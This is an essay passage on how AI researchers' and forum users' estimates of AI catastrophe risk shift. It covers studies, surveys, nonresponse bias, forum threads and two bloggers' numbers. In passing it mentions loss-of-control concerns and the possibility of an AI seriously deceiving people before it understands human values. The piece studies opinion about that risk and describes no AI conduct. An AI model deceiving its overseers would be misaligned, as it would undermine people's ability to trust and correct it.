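Experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students rate nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short texts chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

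The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that experts hold coherent views of AI that a short text can't easily change. But his study could have detected only a large effect, because just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. The reading also took less than five minutes, compared with an hour at Harvard.

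Longer arguments have not been much more persuasive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity. Hadshar and the institute explain that the rules rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accurate forecasts. The experts still finished much more worried about AI than the superforecasters.

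The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them look for the reasons. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. If discussion moves experts so little, most of their mind-changes probably come from events, and many of the best-known mind-changes followed new models. Researchers would therefore learn more by questioning a panel soon after an important release than on a fixed date.

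### Surveys that ask once

A one-off survey can show how unusual the publicized experts are, though not who changed their mind. In autumn 2025 Ananya Karanam of University College London described a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. When asked "What worries you most about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

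Karanam presents this as a corrective to media stories about extinction. It is good evidence that most AI researchers don't spend their time worrying about extinction. However, the researchers were asked for their chief worry, not a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe decades from now might still name misinformation, because it is happening today.

The 3% also depends on how the coders defined the category. They put another 4% of answers under "alignment and control", 2% under "advanced AI" and 1% under "disempowerment". Adding these to the 3% gives about 10%, which is still small, or slightly less if some answers received more than one label. Karanam did most of the coding by hand and acknowledges that it required judgement.

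In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, many more researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but the surveys asked such different questions that both results can be right. For the 2023 question that the Harvard poll adapted, Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The average is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts had asked a different sample the same question in 2022, and the median answer was also 5%. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became publicly alarmed about AI. This suggests that the typical researcher's estimate didn't rise with theirs, though many individual estimates might have moved in opposite directions without changing the median.

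The 2023 results, including the 5% figure, are too old to show what experts believe now. The researchers answered before three years of rapid progress, which included several generations of new models. No later survey is a direct replacement. University College London's is larger, but it asks about worries instead of probabilities. LEAP asks the same people for probabilities repeatedly, but it includes far fewer AI researchers.

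### Who doesn't answer

Editors don't choose whose answers a survey receives, but experts still choose whether to reply. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' survey. Field thinks experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his questions and sceptics less likely. To limit this, he reported results for safety researchers, academics and industry staff separately. This prevents a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the total, but it doesn't help if the academics who replied were more worried than those who didn't.

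Even a modest difference in response rates can change the conclusion. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If people who agreed were only two-thirds as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 53%, a majority. The finding that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is less sensitive to such differences. If those people were one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would still be 69%.

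Panels have a subtler version of this problem, because changing one's mind can affect whether one keeps answering. This is a greater danger than members starting out with different views from their colleagues, since a panel that differed only in that way could still measure changes fairly well. Someone who stops worrying about AI may lose interest in surveys about it, just as some researchers leave the field. If ten members become worried and ten become hopeful, but half of the hopeful ones stop replying, the panel will record ten changes toward worry and five toward hope. This would look like r = 2 even though no journalist was involved.

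Organisers could check whether dropouts skew the results by asking a random sample of them one question, such as whether AI now seems more or less dangerous than when they joined. They could also publish the last known estimates of everyone who dropped out. If most of the dropouts had been growing more optimistic, readers would know that the remaining answers are skewed toward pessimism.

An employee who has changed their mind after seeing an unreleased model may not be allowed to say why. A commenter on the forum LessWrong claimed in 2023 that many people were reacting to improvements in language models that they couldn't discuss publicly. The person who had started the discussion asked for evidence and said they hadn't been able to find anyone who seemed to be doing this. One advantage of an anonymous survey over a blog post is that it can record such an employee's estimate without the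 reason.

### Open invitations on forums

Forum threads that invite people to report changes of mind take little effort, are public and easy to search, and collect changes too small for anyone to write an article about. The commenter's claim about secret improvements comes from one such thread, *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up?* ("LW" is LessWrong). The title leaves open whether estimates rose or fell, although the person asking argued that language models looked safer than the AI people had imagined.

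Six people answered directly. One had become more worried, because language models showed that an AI could be capable without being moral and were so cheap to run. Another had become less worried, because AI might now understand what people mean by "good" before it could seriously deceive them. The other four reported no clear change in their estimate or had changed their minds about something else. In the comments, one person's already high p(doom) had risen modestly, and another person had shortened their timeline. In total, two people moved toward concern, one moved toward hope, and five did neither.

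At the end of 2023, somebody on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what updates people had made that year. Two people said which way their p(doom) had moved, and both had lowered it slightly, one from around 30% to around 25%. Both were encouraged that governments or the public had begun to take AI seriously, and neither gave better alignment as the main reason. One was also relieved that Hinton and Bengio had endorsed the field's concerns, but later added that training a model to behave well looked harder than expected.

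The best-known cases of experts becoming more worried may therefore have made some people more hopeful. If a famous scientist's warning leads governments to act, someone who was already worried can reasonably lower their estimate of the risk, but a newspaper reader would hear only about the scientist's change of mind.

In a New Year thread on LessWrong, people were asked more generally what they had changed their minds about in 2023. Most answers were about subjects unrelated to catastrophe, such as cryonics, Twitter and working at Google. The only person who wrote about the danger from AI had become much less worried, partly because human values now seemed simpler to specify. In a short reply in another such thread, Quintin Pope wrote that he had become "a lot more optimistic about alignment in the past two weeks", a kind of shift that his well-known essays do not record.

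A thread about 2024 instead asked what had lowered people's p(doom), so both people who answered at length had become more hopeful. One thought developers could make models safer by choosing their training data carefully. The other cited rumours that progress in large training runs had slowed, and the growing appeal of building AI that simply follows instructions.

| What the thread asked | Toward concern | Toward hope | No change, unclear or about timing |
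|---|---|---|---|
| How did your p(doom) change after language models? | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Which updates did you make in 2023? | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| What did you change your mind about in 2023? (answers about AI danger only) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What made your p(doom) go down in 2024? | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row provides no evidence of which way opinion moved overall. People who had become more worried in 2024 had nothing to contribute, so the result would have been the same whether they were rare or common. A thread asking what had raised people's p(doom) would be biased the other way. These threads are still useful for collecting reasons, and for finding hopeful people to include in a study that matches them with worried ones.

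The other three threads contain two moves toward concern and four toward hope. If both directions were equally common, a split at least this favourable to hope would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the tally is weak evidence about which is more common. It does show that moves toward hope are easy to find when someone asks a neutral question.

Forums have their own selection effects. Many regular readers of these two were worried about AI long before 2023, and people who start with a high estimate have more room to lower it. People who haven't changed their minds usually don't reply, although more of them than usual did in the thread about language models. Few of those who answered would count as AI experts, and one said they weren't one. Forum threads are therefore best used as a second list of mind-changes to compare with those in the news.

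### Two people who published their numbers

In August 2026 the blogger Liam Robins explained in a forum post why his p(doom) had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in a little over a year. Nathan Young had reported the opposite change on the same forum, a fall from about 5% to about 1%. Neither man is an AI researcher.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) lists claims that would each prevent a catastrophe if true, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Intelligence yields moral goodness". He gives each one a probability and combines them. In 2025 this produced a P(doom) of 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. He cut it by more than a factor of ten because predictions of the end of the world had always failed, superforecasters expected things to go well, and AI developers and government officials seemed calm.

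In 2026 the list of claims gave an estimate of 42.2%. By then Robins thought most of the earlier reduction had been a mistake. He kept only the superforecasters' estimate, a 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and gave it a weight of 60% instead of 80%. He trusted the superforecasters less partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The combined estimate was 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22%, or 17.42%.

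If Robins had used the new method in 2025, his estimate would have been about 15.5%. On that comparison, only about two of the 14 percentage points came from new judgements about AI, and the rest came from changing the formula. Robins also attributes most of the increase to the method. He had become more hopeful on one question, because dangerous incidents had appeared gradually and developers and officials had begun to respond.

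The division isn't perfectly clean. Robins had lowered his estimate because insiders seemed calm, and he dropped that reduction partly because they no longer did. He points to a July 2026 statement about loss of control, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. Public warnings therefore helped to change his estimate, so counting both the warnings and his change of mind would count some of the same evidence twice. He also says that the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk had risen since earlier rounds of the panel, but the institute's summary of the 2026 round gives no such comparison.

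Young was much less formal. He called his change a matter of "vibes" and said he had written the post in about 30 minutes. The post lists eleven considerations, of which five lower the risk, three raise it and three could go either way. One of the five was that expected dates for artificial general intelligence seemed to be moving later, a trend that reversed in the AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026. One commenter couldn't see why the considerations should add up to a fall from 5% to 1%.

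Robins's odds of catastrophe grew about sixfold and Young's shrank about fivefold, so by that measure the changes are about the same size. But Robins moved by 14 percentage points and Young by 4. A journalist would probably find Robins's change more striking, and his post, which followed a debate, also gives two exact figures. A fall from a low starting point always looks small in percentage points, even when the person has greatly changed their mind. Anyone recording the size of mind-changes should therefore record the change in odds as well.

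### Looking for the hopeful on purpose

In 2019, before most of these sources existed, AI Impacts sought out the less heard side by interviewing researchers who thought AI would probably turn out safe by default, including Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. A common reason they gave was that AI would develop gradually, so developers would notice and fix problems as they arose. Jan Leike and Adrià Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument today, which suggests that language models strengthened an older case for hope as well as creating a new one.

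The interviewers chose people for being relatively optimistic, so the project can't show how common optimism was. It also didn't record mind-changes, because it asked about current views. But it put named people's opinions on record before anyone knew how they would react to ChatGPT. One of them, Christiano, was among the prominent experts warning about a loss of control in September 2026.

Someone could now interview the whole group again with the same questions and count the changes in both directions. Because people chosen for their optimism have more room to become worried than more hopeful, a fair design would also return to an equal number of researchers who were already worried in 2019. It would report every answer, including those of people who hadn't changed their minds.
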